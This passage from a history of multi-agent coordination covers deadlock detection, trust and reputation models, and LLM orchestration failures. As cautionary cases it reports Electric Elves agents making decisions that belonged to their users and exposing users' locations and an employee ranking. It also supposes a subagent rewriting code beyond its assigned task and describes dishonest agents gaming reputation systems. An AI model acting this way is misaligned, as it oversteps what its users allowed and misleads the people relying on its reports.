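- One Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
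- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give. It had again generalised from too few examples, and acted when the time limit ran out.

The time limit ended the waiting, but it let the agent make decisions that belonged to a person. Friday had asked because the user was better placed to decide, and that was still true after five minutes of silence. Guessing is a reasonable fallback when a mistake does little harm, as with lunch, but not when it cancels a meeting with the director.

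Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a planned sequence of steps. Friday could ask the user, postpone the meeting to gain time, ask again, and decide alone only at the end. It chose the sequence with the best expected result, taking into account the quality of each possible decision, the chance that the user would answer in time, and the harm from waiting and postponing.

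Suppose the user's answer is worth 10 to the team, Friday's own guess is worth 2 on average, and there is a 40% chance that the user answers within five minutes. If waiting itself costs nothing, asking and then guessing is worth

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2.

Friday could instead use the extra time from one 15-minute postponement, which costs the team 2 and gives a 70% chance of an answer if the first five minutes bring none. This is worth

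0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − 2) = 7.4.

If a guess could cancel an important meeting, and so had an average value of −20, the gap would be much larger. Guessing after five minutes would be worth −8, and postponing first would be worth 3.4. Planning ahead also lets Friday choose one long delay over dozens of short ones.

The new version made many thousands of decisions over several months, and Scerri and colleagues judged them consistently sensible. But some users wanted a guarantee that particular decisions would be left to them. The researchers added safety constraints that let a user forbid or require an action regardless of what the calculation favoured. These constraints protect the user even when the calculation relies on wrong estimates. Designers of LLM agents can provide the same protection by using ordinary code to block forbidden tool calls, rather than instructing the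 model not to make them.

The Electric Elves project set out to study coordination among agents, but it also ran into problems with privacy and social norms in the office. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) lists both among the issues that the researchers had not anticipated. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 44*, the agents published their users' locations and revealed a ranking of employees that they used to settle conflicts between meetings. Posting locations on a web page was one of Friday's intended functions, so comparing the agents' plans would not have exposed the privacy problem.

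## 1983 to 2003: detecting deadlock and dead agents

Tambe's helicopter company waited forever for a scout that had crashed. Operating system designers had long known about another kind of endless wait, called deadlock, in which no program has failed but each is waiting for another. *System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) surveyed ways to prevent deadlock, detect it and recover from it.

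### Four conditions for deadlock

Suppose each subagent in the online shop needs two things, and only one subagent can use each thing at a time:

- The database subagent has locked the accounts table and needs the test server to try out its change.
- The test subagent is using the test server and needs the login code, to add a test to it.
- The page subagent has locked the login code and needs the accounts table, to try out a new query.

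None of the agents in a deadlock can proceed. Coffman and colleagues listed four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur, so removing any one of them prevents it.

| Condition | How to remove it in the shop | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only one agent can use a resource at a time | Run a second test server, so the database subagent can finish and free the table | Impossible for some resources |
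| Agents keep what they have while they wait for more | Make each subagent request both things at once and start only when it has both | Resources sit unused |
| Nobody can take a resource from the agent using it | Take the login code from the page subagent and return it later | Half-finished edits may be lost |
| The agents wait in a circle | Number the resources and let agents request them only in ascending order | Agents must lock some things before they need them |

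Suppose the accounts table is numbered 1, the login code 2 and the test server 3. The page subagent must now lock the table before the login code, and the test subagent must lock the login code before the test server. An agent that holds one resource can then wait only for another with a higher number. Agents can't wait for each other in a circle, because the numbers would have to keep rising all the way round and still return to where they started.

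A designer can build such a rule into the system, so that no program can break it, or ask programmers to follow it as a convention. Coffman and colleagues described IBM's OS/360 operating system, which did some of each. It always acquired storage, devices and data in a fixed order before starting a step of a job. But running tasks could lock further resources in any order, so a careless programmer could still create a circle of tasks waiting for each other. For LLM agents, a program that hands out locks could enforce the order by refusing any request that breaks it.

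### Why a dead agent needs a different cure

If prevention fails, someone has to break the circle of waiting. Coffman and colleagues suggested aborting the deadlocked tasks one at a time until the rest could continue, or finding the least disruptive set of resources to take away. In the shop, stopping any one of the three subagents is enough. If the test subagent has done two minutes of work and the others have done half an hour, it is the obvious one to stop.

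Suppose instead that the database subagent crashes while it holds the accounts table. The page subagent waits for the table but, as with the crashed scout, there is no circle to break. Stopping the page subagent doesn't help, because its replacement will wait for the same table. The orchestrator has to discover the crash, release the lock and give the unfinished database work to another subagent.

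### Finding a circle with three messages

An agent that sees every message can easily detect a circular wait by drawing an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent it is waiting for and looking for a loop. An orchestrator can do this as long as its subagents communicate only through it. If they can also contact one another directly, it may miss some waits.

*Distributed Deadlock Detection*, published by Chandy, Misra and Haas in 1983, describes a method that needs no central agent. One version is for databases spread over several computers. On each computer, a program called a controller manages the local resources and tracks which processes hold them and which are waiting for them. The controllers send one another short messages, called probes, to look for a loop of processes waiting on each other.

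Suppose each subagent in the shop runs on its own computer. Let the database subagent be number 1, the test subagent 2 and the page subagent 3. A probe is a set of three numbers. The first identifies the agent whose wait started the search, the second identifies the probe's sender, and the third identifies its receiver.

1. Subagent 1 is waiting for the test server, so its controller sends the probe (1, 1, 2) to the controller of subagent 2.
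2. That controller confirms that subagent 2 is idle, that it still has what subagent 1 wants, and that no earlier probe has reported subagent 1's dependence on it. It records the dependence and sends (1, 2, 3).
3. The controller of subagent 3 makes the same checks and sends (1, 3, 1).
4. The controller of subagent 1 receives a probe that started with its own subagent. Subagent 1 is therefore waiting, through the other two, for itself, and the controller declares a deadlock.

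If the page subagent were still working, its controller would discard the probe and the search would end there. This is correct because the subagent may yet finish and release the login code. A search never takes more probes than there are links between communicating agents. Controllers can also save messages by starting a search only after an agent has been idle for some time.

Agents often wait for information rather than a lock, and any of several agents may be able to supply it. A loop of waiting agents then does not prove a deadlock, because an agent outside the loop might still answer. Chandy and colleagues therefore designed a second version with queries and replies. To start a search, an idle agent sends a query to every agent whose message would let it continue. An idle agent that receives the query for the first time passes it on in the same way, and replies once it has a reply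 to every query it sent. If the same query reaches it again, it replies at once. A working agent discards the query. The agent that started the search declares a deadlock only if every agent it asked has replied.

If the three subagents are waiting for messages from one another in the same circle, three queries travel around it and three replies travel back. But if a message from the orchestrator could also restart the database subagent, and the orchestrator is still working, the orchestrator discards the query it receives. One reply is then missing, so the database subagent correctly goes on waiting.

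Chandy and colleagues proved that both versions find all true deadlocks and report no false ones, provided that messages always arrive eventually and in the order sent. They also noted that a failed agent must still answer, or something else must detect the failure and answer for it. Otherwise the search stops at the dead agent, whose silence looks the same as a busy agent's.

An agent in an endless loop also looks busy. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever leave its loop, because this is the halting problem. The method would therefore miss the livelock in which the page subagent's fixes keep breaking one test or another.

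The algorithm may also fail if an agent is wrong about whom it is waiting for. Controllers have this information in their own records when agents wait for locks, but an agent waiting for a message has to know whose answer it needs and report it truthfully. Suppose the page subagent needs a field name from the database subagent but reports that it is waiting for the developer. The query then goes to the developer, and the algorithm misses the circle. An older program's code specifies which messages it is waiting for, but an LLM subagent would have to work this out from its conversation and could get it wrong.

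### Traffic laws for robots

Agents have to exchange messages to search for deadlocks, and to negotiate whenever they get in each other's way. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) wanted to avoid most of this with rules fixed in advance, which they called social laws. They had in mind a Stanford project to fill a planned building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. If every robot keeps to the right, they can avoid head-on collisions without exchanging messages.

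Researchers worked out traffic laws for robots on a square grid of paths, like the aisles of a warehouse. If the robots cannot sense one another, a law can send them all along one winding route that passes through every point of the grid and returns to the start. The robots never collide, but on a grid of 100 by 100 points, one may need 9,999 steps to reach the point just behind it.

Shoham and Tennenholtz warned that simple traffic laws for robots quickly lead to deadlocks. For example, robots that can sense their neighbours could give way to traffic from the right, as drivers do. If four of them reach a crossing at the same time from four directions, each has another on its right, so none may move.

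Their own, more complicated law for these robots divides the grid into blocks separated by one-way streets, lets robots through junctions in order of arrival, limits how often they may turn, and prescribes a route and a waiting time inside each block. When there are few robots for the size of the grid, a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes about *t* + 2*n*, where *n* is the length of one side. A trip of *n* steps therefore takes about three times as long. A long enough trip uses hardly any extra energy, because a waiting robot can switch itself off.

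Most of the delay comes from the prescribed waiting. If a robot that has stopped can take its next step in 1.5 time units, compared with the usual 1, a law without those waits cuts the trip to about 1.5 times its normal length. Shoham and Tennenholtz suggested that better acceleration might therefore be worth more than sophisticated communication between robots.

A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer ways to reach its own goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz called a law useful if an agent can always get from any important state to any other, whatever the others do within the law. Finding such a law is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every large case. But designers need to find it only once, before the agents start work. The problem is also easier if only a few laws affect each part of an agent's state. In *Minimal Social Laws*,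 Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) looked for useful laws that restrict agents as little as possible, to leave them the most room to adapt if their abilities or goals change.

All these guarantees assume that every agent obeys the laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz left open how much harm a rogue agent could do. Tennenholtz (1998) added that when agents have different designers, some laws may be irrational to follow. For example, a robot with an urgent delivery might gain by driving the wrong way down an empty street.

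### Moving exception handling out of the agents

Designers cannot prevent every failure with rules, since an agent can die without breaking any. In a contract net, the manager usually dealt with this by setting a time limit and announcing the task again if no result arrived. Klein and Dellarocas (1999) instead proposed a shared service, which they compared to a "coordination doctor". It looks for symptoms of trouble throughout the system and prescribes treatments from a general collection.

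*Domain-Independent Exception Handling Services That Increase Robustness in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2000) defines an exception as any departure from the way the agents should work together, and it lists circular waits, livelock and the death of an agent separately. It calls agents that deal with exceptions themselves "survivalists". Such agents are hard to write because each programmer has to anticipate every problem. The agents also rarely have an overview of the system or the authority to stop a misbehaving agent. "Citizens", by contrast, follow simple rules and leave most problems to institutions, as people leave crime to the police.

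In the proposed system, each new agent registers and receives a sentinel, a program that passes on its messages and watches for broken commitments. A contract notary records which agent is working for whom. The sentinel draws on a library of failures and remedies for the agents' method of coordination. To build the library, Klein and Dellarocas listed what each participant relies on the others to do, then asked how each commitment could fail. A message, for instance, can arrive garbled, go to the wrong place or come at the wrong time. They found 17 commitments between agents in the contract net. The library, which also covered other methods, had more than 300 kinds of failure and their remedies.

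Some of these exceptions involve no faulty agent. In resource poaching, long, low-priority tasks occupy all the contractors just before urgent tasks arrive. A single manager cannot easily detect this. The service can, by comparing the average priority of waiting tasks with that of tasks in progress, and it can then tell contractors to switch.

### Timeouts against the service

*An Experimental Evaluation of Domain-Independent Fault Handling Services in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Dellarocas and Klein, 2000) tested the idea on agent death. In its simulated contract net, each large task could split into as many as four levels. The agent at the top hired two contractors, each contractor hired two more, and so on, for 15 agents in all.

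Timeouts handle a death badly in such a tree. Suppose a contractor on the lowest level dies. Its manager waits until the promised deadline, then starts again with a new contractor. This makes the manager late, so the agent above gives up on it too, although it is still working. The restarts can spread to the top, which Dellarocas and Klein called "unzippering". When an agent that has contractors of its own dies, they continue with work that nobody will collect.

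The service regularly asked each contractor whether it was alive. When a contractor died, the service told that contractor's manager to announce the task again at once and removed the dead agent from the list of available contractors. The service also created a stand-in to find a new customer for any work the dead agent had ordered. The stand-in could bid a short completion time because part of that work was already done.

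The researchers ran three large tasks at a time. At full size, these needed 42 contractors at once, so a pool of 50 was more than enough and a pool of 16 was far too small. Long tasks took ten times as long as short ones. Whenever a contractor died, a new one with the same skills replaced it in the pool.

- With long tasks and several levels of contracting, timeouts raised the average completion time to between 600% and 700% of what it was without failures. With the service, it was at most 160% to 216%. This held for both pool sizes.
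- With short tasks and 50 contractors, the service kept the average within 1% of the time without failures and clearly did better than timeouts.
- With short tasks and only 16 contractors, timeouts did slightly better, mainly when there was just one level of contracting. A short task lasted only about twice as long as the gap between polls, so the service saved little time by detecting deaths early. It also sent managers back sooner to compete for contractors that were already overloaded. With more levels, the difference seemed to disappear.

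The slowest task finished sooner with the service in all four combinations of task length and pool size. Parsons and Klein (2004) later applied the approach to double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both make offers, and again reported encouraging results.

However, the experiment compares the service with a rather crude use of timeouts. A manager could poll its own contractors, and the results don't separate the benefit of polling from the benefit of having a shared service do it. A manager would find it harder to rescue abandoned work itself, because that requires a record of who was working for whom.

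The simulated network was also reliable, so an agent that failed to answer really was dead. Chandra and Toueg point out in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* that on many real networks it is inherently difficult to tell a crashed process from a very slow one. Like Smith's managers, the service therefore risks duplicating work if it gives up too soon, but if it waits longer, it responds later to real deaths. An orchestrator has the same problem when a subagent stops sending messages during a 20-minute test run.

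A shared service is not always the better choice. When a contractor refuses an award, telling the manager is the quickest solution, and Smith's protocol already allowed it. The service can also fail. Klein and Dellarocas suggested having a second sentinel watch each sentinel, so that a replacement could take over if the watched one died.

### What each method needs from the agents

| Method | What the agents must do |
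|---|---|
| A lock program that enforces a fixed order | Nothing, if they cannot bypass it |
| Probes for locks | Obtain their locks through the controllers |
| Queries for messages | Know whom they are waiting for, report it truthfully, and pass on queries and replies |
| Social laws adopted as conventions | Obey, without exception |
| Timeouts | Nothing, because silence triggers the retry |
| The exception-handling service | Answer polls, and cancel or announce tasks again when told to |

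The service can do some of its work without the agents' cooperation. For example, a sentinel that handles all of an agent's messages can remove bids from unreliable contractors before a manager sees them.

A dishonest contractor can evade both polling and timeouts. Klein and Dellarocas described one that claims every skill, offers to do any task almost instantly, and then returns wrong results. It answers every poll and meets every deadline, so a manager that chooses the fastest bid will keep hiring it. Their remedy was to record how well each agent had kept its past contracts and to exclude agents with poor records. This works only if someone can judge the results and an excluded agent cannot return under a new name.

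## 1994 to 2006: trust, reputation and promises that others can check

Dishonest contractors were not a concern in Smith's contract net, because the same designers built every node. During the 1990s, researchers increasingly wanted agents from different owners to trade and work together. In *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006) call a system open if agents with different owners can join and leave it at any time. They expect that the agents in such a system are likely to be self-interested and may be unreliable, that no agent can know everything about the others, and that no central authority controls them all.

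A manager in an open system can't read a contractor's code or assume the contractor means well. It needs to know what the contractor has promised, in terms a third party could check, and how likely the contractor is to keep the promise.

### Messages defined by private beliefs

Agents from different makers also need a common language. One of the first was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, which came out of a DARPA project that began around 1990. A KQML message includes its type, sender, receiver and content. For example, agent A can send agent B a "tell" message with the content "raining" to report something from A's store of knowledge.

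In the late 1990s the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, drafted its own language based on France Télécom's Arcol, which had stricter rules. Agent A could inform agent B that it was raining only if A believed it was raining, believed that B did not, and intended B to believe it.

In 1998 researchers at North Carolina State University objected that nobody outside an agent can check conditions that refer to its beliefs. If agent A reports rain on a dry day, it may be lying, its sensor may be broken, or its code may contain nothing that corresponds to a belief. A standard is useful only if people can determine which agent broke it when an exchange goes wrong. If the standard refers to beliefs, the only evidence is what A's designer wrote about the program, and any designer can add a comment saying the program is correct.

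Arcol's rules also prevented some ordinary business. After haggling, a seller could not close the deal with "so the price is $5", because the seller believes that the buyer already knows the price. The rules made sense for Arcol's original purpose, which was communication between a program and a single human user, but agents that negotiate cannot assume that others are sincere. KQML did not require sincerity, but projects interpreted it differently, so it split into dialects. Both languages used statements and requests as their basic messages, and neither had a basic message for making a promise.

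The critics proposed defining messages by public convention instead. For example, a bidder at an auction owes the price even if he did not mean to buy. Joint persistent goals had the same weakness as Arcol because they also consisted of beliefs and goals that outsiders could not inspect.

### Commitments on the public record

A social commitment is a promise with four parts: the debtor who makes it, the creditor who receives it, a condition, and a result. If the condition becomes true, the debtor owes the creditor the result.

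Suppose the online shop needs boxes, and a supplier's agent offers to deliver 500 by Tuesday if the shop pays $200 by Friday. In the usual notation, this is

C(supplier, shop, $200 paid by Friday, 500 boxes delivered by Tuesday).

Agents can change a commitment through six operations.

| Operation | Who performs it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The supplier makes the offer |
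| Discharge | Debtor | The supplier delivers the boxes |
| Cancel | Debtor | The supplier withdraws its promise |
| Release | Creditor | The shop tells the supplier that it no longer needs the boxes |
| Delegate | Debtor | The supplier passes the duty to another factory |
| Assign | Creditor | The shop transfers its right to the boxes to a sister company |

The supplier creates the commitment on Monday. The shop pays on Wednesday, which meets the condition, so the supplier now owes the boxes unconditionally. The supplier's cutting machine then breaks, so it delegates the duty to another factory, which discharges the commitment by delivering the boxes the following Monday. Anyone with the messages, the payment record and the delivery receipt can verify each step without knowing what any of the agents believed.

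Rules called metacommitments limit these operations. For example, one rule might let the supplier cancel after payment only if it refunds the money, and another might keep the supplier responsible if the factory fails to deliver. These rules serve much the same purpose as Jennings's conventions and Sandholm and Lesser's penalties.

The North Carolina researchers wanted to publish such commitments as parts of roles. An agent that joined a market as a seller would have to answer requests for prices and honour each quote for a set time. Instead of requiring sincerity, they required a seller to quote every buyer the same price within a given period, which others could observe.

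A system still has to decide which messages create a commitment. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a procurement example in which a buyer wants 100 units, the supplier can provide 90, and a third company transports them. The companies' agents exchange proposals, but an "accept" in that conversation binds nobody. The software registers commitments only after each company confirms the same version of the agreement.

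If a road closure then forces the companies to agree on a later delivery date, they could easily forget the buyer's promise to pay, because payment is not due until the buyer has accepted the goods. The software therefore lists all outstanding commitments and requires the amendment to specify what happens to each. In cases that Wang and colleagues designed to challenge this check, the outcome was correct 74% of the time with it and 32% without it.

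A public record reveals a broken promise only if somebody can observe the result. Boxes are easy to count, but it is much harder to verify that a login page handles every closed account correctly. The record also cannot stop a supplier from taking the money and delivering nothing, so the shop still has to judge in advance whether the supplier is likely to deliver.

### Trust as a number

Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, proposed that agents use a number to make this judgement. His scale runs from −1 (complete distrust) up to, but not including, +1. He excluded +1 because it would be blind trust, which requires no thought about the other agent. Zero can mean that the agent has no information about the other, whereas distrust normally needs a reason.

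Marsh distinguished three kinds of trust. Basic trust is an agent's overall readiness to trust, based on all its past experience. General trust is its trust in a particular agent, and situational trust is its trust in that agent to do a particular job. For example, Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane.

He calculated situational trust as

U × I × T,

where U is how much the agent stands to gain, I is how important the job is to it, and T is its estimate of general trust, taken from similar past dealings. The agent cooperates if the result is above a threshold of

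I × R / (C + T),

where R is the risk it perceives and C is how competent it thinks the other agent is.

Suppose the shop is considering a courier, with U = 0.8, I = 0.9, R = 0.5 and C = 0.6. The shop's trust in the courier on three earlier jobs was 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. A realist, in Marsh's terms, uses the average, 0.7. Its situational trust is 0.50, which is above the threshold of 0.35, so it hires the courier. A pessimist uses the lowest value, 0.4. Its situational trust is only 0.29 and its threshold rises to 0.45, so it refuses. An optimist uses the highest value, 0.9, and hires the courier.

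Marsh acknowledged that multiplication sometimes gives strange answers. If an agent distrusts a partner and also expects to lose from the job, multiplying the two negative numbers gives positive trust. Another problem is that importance cancels out, because it multiplies both the trust and the threshold. The shop therefore makes the same decision whether the delivery is trivial or vital, unless it also changes its estimate of the risk. But a reader can find such faults only because the formulas are explicit, and Marsh wrote that he would rather be obviously wrong than imprecise.

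### Trust as a set of beliefs

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, agreed that trust has degrees but objected to reducing it to a single probability. They were responding mainly to economists and game theorists. The economist Oliver Williamson had argued that if trust is just an estimate of risk, the word adds nothing and researchers should drop it. They agreed with that inference but denied that trust is only an estimate of risk.

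In their account, an agent that trusts another for some goal has several beliefs about it:

- The other agent is able to do the job.
- It is willing, meaning that it intends to do the job and will not change its mind.
- The trusting agent depends on it. This dependence is strong if the agent needs the other's help, and weak if it could manage without help but would do better with it.

The agent also considers outside circumstances, such as whether the roads are open. It calculates its degree of trust by multiplying the strengths of its beliefs about ability, willingness and circumstances.

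Suppose the shop rates one courier at 0.9 for ability and 0.6 for willingness, and another at 0.6 for ability and 0.9 for willingness. If nothing outside can interfere, both get a score of 0.54. A bonus for punctual delivery might make the first courier more reliable, but the second needs training or an easier route. If the score is low because a road has flooded, the shop should look for another road rather than another courier. An agent that stores only the 0.54 can't tell which remedy to try. Hübner, Ben-Naim and colleagues later made a similar complaint about numerical models and expressed the theory in formal logic.

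The product is correct only if the beliefs are independent, as Castelfranchi and Falcone assumed. An agent also needs more than the product to make the decision, because two agents with the same beliefs may accept different risks. Castelfranchi and Falcone suggested a limit on acceptable damage, so that an agent could refuse a job whose failure would be disastrous, even if failure was very unlikely.

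Castelfranchi and Falcone also connected trust to how much freedom an agent gives when it delegates. In open delegation, the contractor makes its own choices and plans, as when the shop's orchestrator tells a subagent to build the "close my account" page. The orchestrator could instead specify every file and function. An agent that trusts too much delegates openly to a contractor that can't make good choices, and checks its work too little. One that trusts too little gives instructions that leave no room for what the contractor knows, and its checks waste time and get in the contractor's way. Castelfranchi and Falcone advised an agent to stop gathering evidence about a contractor when more evidence wouldn't improve the decision enough to justify the effort.

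The contractor may also change the terms itself. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of delegation and levels of adoption*, describe conflicts that arise because a contractor wants to help its client more fully than the client asked. For example, the page subagent might notice a weakness in the shop's payment code and rewrite that code, breaking another subagent's work. A measure of willingness would not predict this failure, because the subagent is willing to do more than it was asked.

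### Eight successes and two failures

Past results are the simplest evidence of how an agent will perform. TRAVOS, a trust model that Teacy and colleagues published in 2005, records each interaction as a success or a failure. It then estimates how likely the next interaction is to succeed, using the Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability.

Suppose an agent succeeds at some fixed rate, and before seeing any results we consider every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the expected rate is

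(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

For 8 successes and 2 failures, this is 9/12, or 0.75. The agent succeeded 80% of the time, but the formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to its record. An agent with no record therefore starts at 0.5, and one with a single success gets 0.67 instead of 1. The additions matter less as the record grows. With 80 successes and 20 failures, the estimate is 0.79.

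The longer record also reduces the estimate's standard deviation, a measure of its likely error, from about 0.12 after 10 results to 0.04 after 100. If the estimate is still too uncertain, an agent using TRAVOS asks other agents how many successes and failures they have had with the same partner. Suppose one of these witnesses reports 10 successes and no failures. If the agent simply adds these to its own record, the estimate rises from 0.75 to 19/22, or 0.86.

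A witness may lie, however. Huynh and colleagues explain that an agent using TRAVOS compares each witness's reports about a partner with its own later experience of that partner, and gives less weight in future to witnesses whose reports did not match.

Huynh and colleagues considered a simple success or failure too crude for many uses. A news service might always be accurate but often late, and a reader who needs speed would rate it lower than one who needs accuracy. The basic formula also ignores the order of results, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that has just failed twice from one whose two failures came at the start. It is also little help with short-lived agents. A subagent created for a single task would always start at 0.5, unless the designer kept a record for the underlying model instead.

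### Four sources of evidence in FIRE

FIRE, the model that Huynh and colleagues developed, rates each aspect of a service from −1 to +1 and draws on four sources:

- Direct experience consists of the agent's own ratings from past interactions.
- Role-based rules come from the agent's owner, such as a rule that an agent with the same owner will be honest.
- Witness reports are other agents' ratings, which the agent has to seek out. It asks two acquaintances, and any that cannot help may each refer it to two more.
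- Certified references are ratings that the contractor has collected from past customers and presents itself, as a job applicant does. Digital signatures show who wrote them and that nobody has altered them.

For each source, FIRE calculates an average that gives newer ratings more weight. In the tests, a rating counted half as much after five rounds. FIRE also calculates how reliable the average is, which depends on how many ratings there are, how recent they are and how well they agree. With the settings from the tests, the reliability is

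(1 − 0.5<sup>w</sup>) × (1 − d/2),

where *w* is the total weight of the ratings, with each new rating counting as 1, and *d* is their average distance from the mean.

Suppose the shop has used a courier once and rated it −0.5. Three witnesses each rate it 0.2, and the courier supplies four references that each rate it 0.9. All the ratings are new, and no role-based rule applies. FIRE multiplies each source's reliability by an importance that the user sets. The table uses the values from the tests.

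| Source | Average rating | Reliability | Importance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own experience | −0.5 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Witnesses | 0.2 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 |
| References | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

The weighted average is 0.04, so the shop should expect mediocre service. A simple average of all eight ratings would have been 0.46. References matter little because a sensible courier shows only its best ones.

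Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market with 100 providers, half of them good or ordinary and the rest bad or unpredictable. They compared it with SPORAS, an earlier model that collects all ratings centrally, and with choosing providers at random. Each method had 500 customers, who could gain or lose up to 10 points in a transaction and got worse service from providers that were far away.

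SPORAS did slightly better on the first transaction, averaging 0.20 points to FIRE's −0.16. By the fifth, FIRE's customers gained 5.06 points, compared with 3.53 for those using SPORAS. Random choice did worst. FIRE used only about a fifth as many ratings as SPORAS in the first ten rounds. It gave extra weight to a customer's own experience, which reflected that customer's distance from the provider, whereas SPORAS treated everyone's ratings alike. FIRE's advantage might therefore be smaller in a market where every customer gets the same service.

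References were particularly useful to newcomers. Customers who had references, witness reports and their own experience approached their best level, about 6 points, within eight transactions. Without references, customers had reached only 2.57 points after ten. When providers and customers moved, joined and left, and the quality of providers changed, customers using FIRE still earned 4 to 5 points, while those using SPORAS did no better than if they had chosen at random.

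However, every agent in these tests reported honestly. Huynh and colleagues called this unrealistic for an open system and left false reports to later work. The results show that FIRE combines honest opinions well, but not that it works when agents lie. Huynh's thesis, *Trust and reputation in open multi-agent systems*, extended the model with a measure of each reporter's credibility.

### How agents can cheat a reputation system

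An agent with a bad record can leave and return under a new name. SPORAS removes the incentive by starting every newcomer at the lowest possible reputation. However, an honest newcomer then has the same reputation as the worst cheat and may struggle to find its first customer. FIRE has no evidence about a new provider either. Huynh and colleagues suggested that the provider join an organisation that guarantees its members' quality, as a car dealer becomes an authorised dealer, so that customers can apply a role-based rule. The organisation then has to check the newcomer instead.

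Agents can also collude by praising one another, and one owner can create many agents to act as satisfied customers. The signatures on FIRE's references do not prevent this, because a colluding agent can validly sign a false reference. A customer using TRAVOS can learn to ignore that agent, but only after dealing with the partner and finding that the praise was false. A witness could also report accurately on unimportant partners until it had enough credibility to lie about an important one.

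Jurca and Faltings proposed a scheme in which broker agents buy reports and sell the combined results, with payments set so that agents who report falsely gradually lose money. Huynh and colleagues cautioned that the scheme accepts only reports of 0 or 1 and may not reward honesty if reports can take other values. They also noted that agents in an open system may have no reason to trust the brokers.

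Even honest customers may inflate their ratings to avoid the consequences of a bad one. A customer that writes a reference reveals its opinion to the provider, which may retaliate or treat that customer better next time to get a higher rating. Huynh and colleagues acknowledged this but did not model it.

In a third kind of attack, an agent behaves well until others trust it, then starts to cheat. In the version of eBay's system that Huynh and colleagues describe, each rating was −1, 0 or +1, and a user's reputation was the sum over six months. A seller with 200 good ratings who then cheated 10 customers would still have a score of 190. The Beta formula also reacts slowly, and still gives 0.93 after 80 successes and then 5 failures.

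FIRE reacts much faster because it gives recent ratings more weight, and in the tests it kept only the latest ten for each provider. If a customer rates a provider once a round and gives five ratings of +1 followed by five of −1, direct trust falls from +1 to −0.33. But bad ratings lose weight just as quickly, so five more ratings of +1 bring it back to +0.33.

Faster forgetting does not help against an agent that earns its reputation on cheap jobs and then cheats once on an expensive one, because the first bad rating comes after the agent has cheated. Marsh's situational trust offers some protection, since a customer would not treat success with small parcels as evidence about valuable ones. A deposit larger than the possible gain from cheating would protect the customer better, if a neutral party holds it and can determine whether the agent cheated.

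## 2023 to 2026: how LLM orchestrators divide and assign work

Contract nets and reputation systems both help choose among agents that could do the same job. The first LLM frameworks mostly skipped that choice. In MetaGPT and ChatDev, two frameworks from 2023 that imitate a software company, the designers wrote the roles in advance. Models are prompted to act as, for example, the chief executive or a programmer, and the work passes between the roles in a fixed order. If the same model plays every role, the "programmer" gets the programming because of its label rather than any greater skill at it.

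*The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), a survey, already described systems that could change the number of agents while running. AgentVerse, another early framework, partly did this by having a model write the list of agents to recruit for each job, in a fixed format that ordinary code can read. *MASLab* (2025) examined how this failed with a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B. On two of three sets of questions, more than half of the failures were format errors that left the system without a final answer. Smith's nodes avoided this problem because programmers had written the code that filled in each slot of a bid.

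The orchestrator in the online shop splits the job into parts and chooses subagents for them at run time. Bids would help little, because three copies of one model hardly differ in ability. Splitting the job is now harder than deciding which subagent gets each part.

### Failures in 1,642 runs

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 traces (full records of runs) from seven frameworks doing programming, mathematics and general office-type tasks. Six experts first read about 150 traces, averaging over 15,000 lines each, without a predefined list of failures, and sorted the failures they found into 14 modes in three groups. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces separately and revised the definitions until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

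The shares below come from the October 2025 version of the paper. Earlier versions give different ones.

| Group | Share of failures | Most common modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), not following the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), assuming instead of asking (6.8%) |
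| Checking the result | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full set. Its agreement with the human experts was lower, at 0.77, and it missed about a quarter of the failures they had marked, so a difference of a point or two between failure modes means little.

None of the 14 failure modes involves giving a task to the wrong agent. That is unsurprising when the designer has fixed the roles and one model plays them all, but it makes the study weaker evidence about how to choose an agent for a task than about how to instruct agents and check their work. In one run, ChatDev's reviewers approved a chess program that compiled but that nobody had tested against the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the overall aim of the task, ChatDev's success improved by 15.6% with the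 same model. Clarifying the roles and giving the chief executive agent the final say improved it by 9.4%.

The seven systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, but they ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were several generations old by late 2026. Newer models may well repeat themselves less. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied the same 14 modes to later work, but only to three case studies. Two matched the list, including one in which agents late in a chain gave a confident probability without checking that earlier agents had found any real evidence. The third did not fit any single mode cleanly. Until somebody repeats the full study on current models, its shares describe the systems of 2024 and 2025.

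### When several agents beat one

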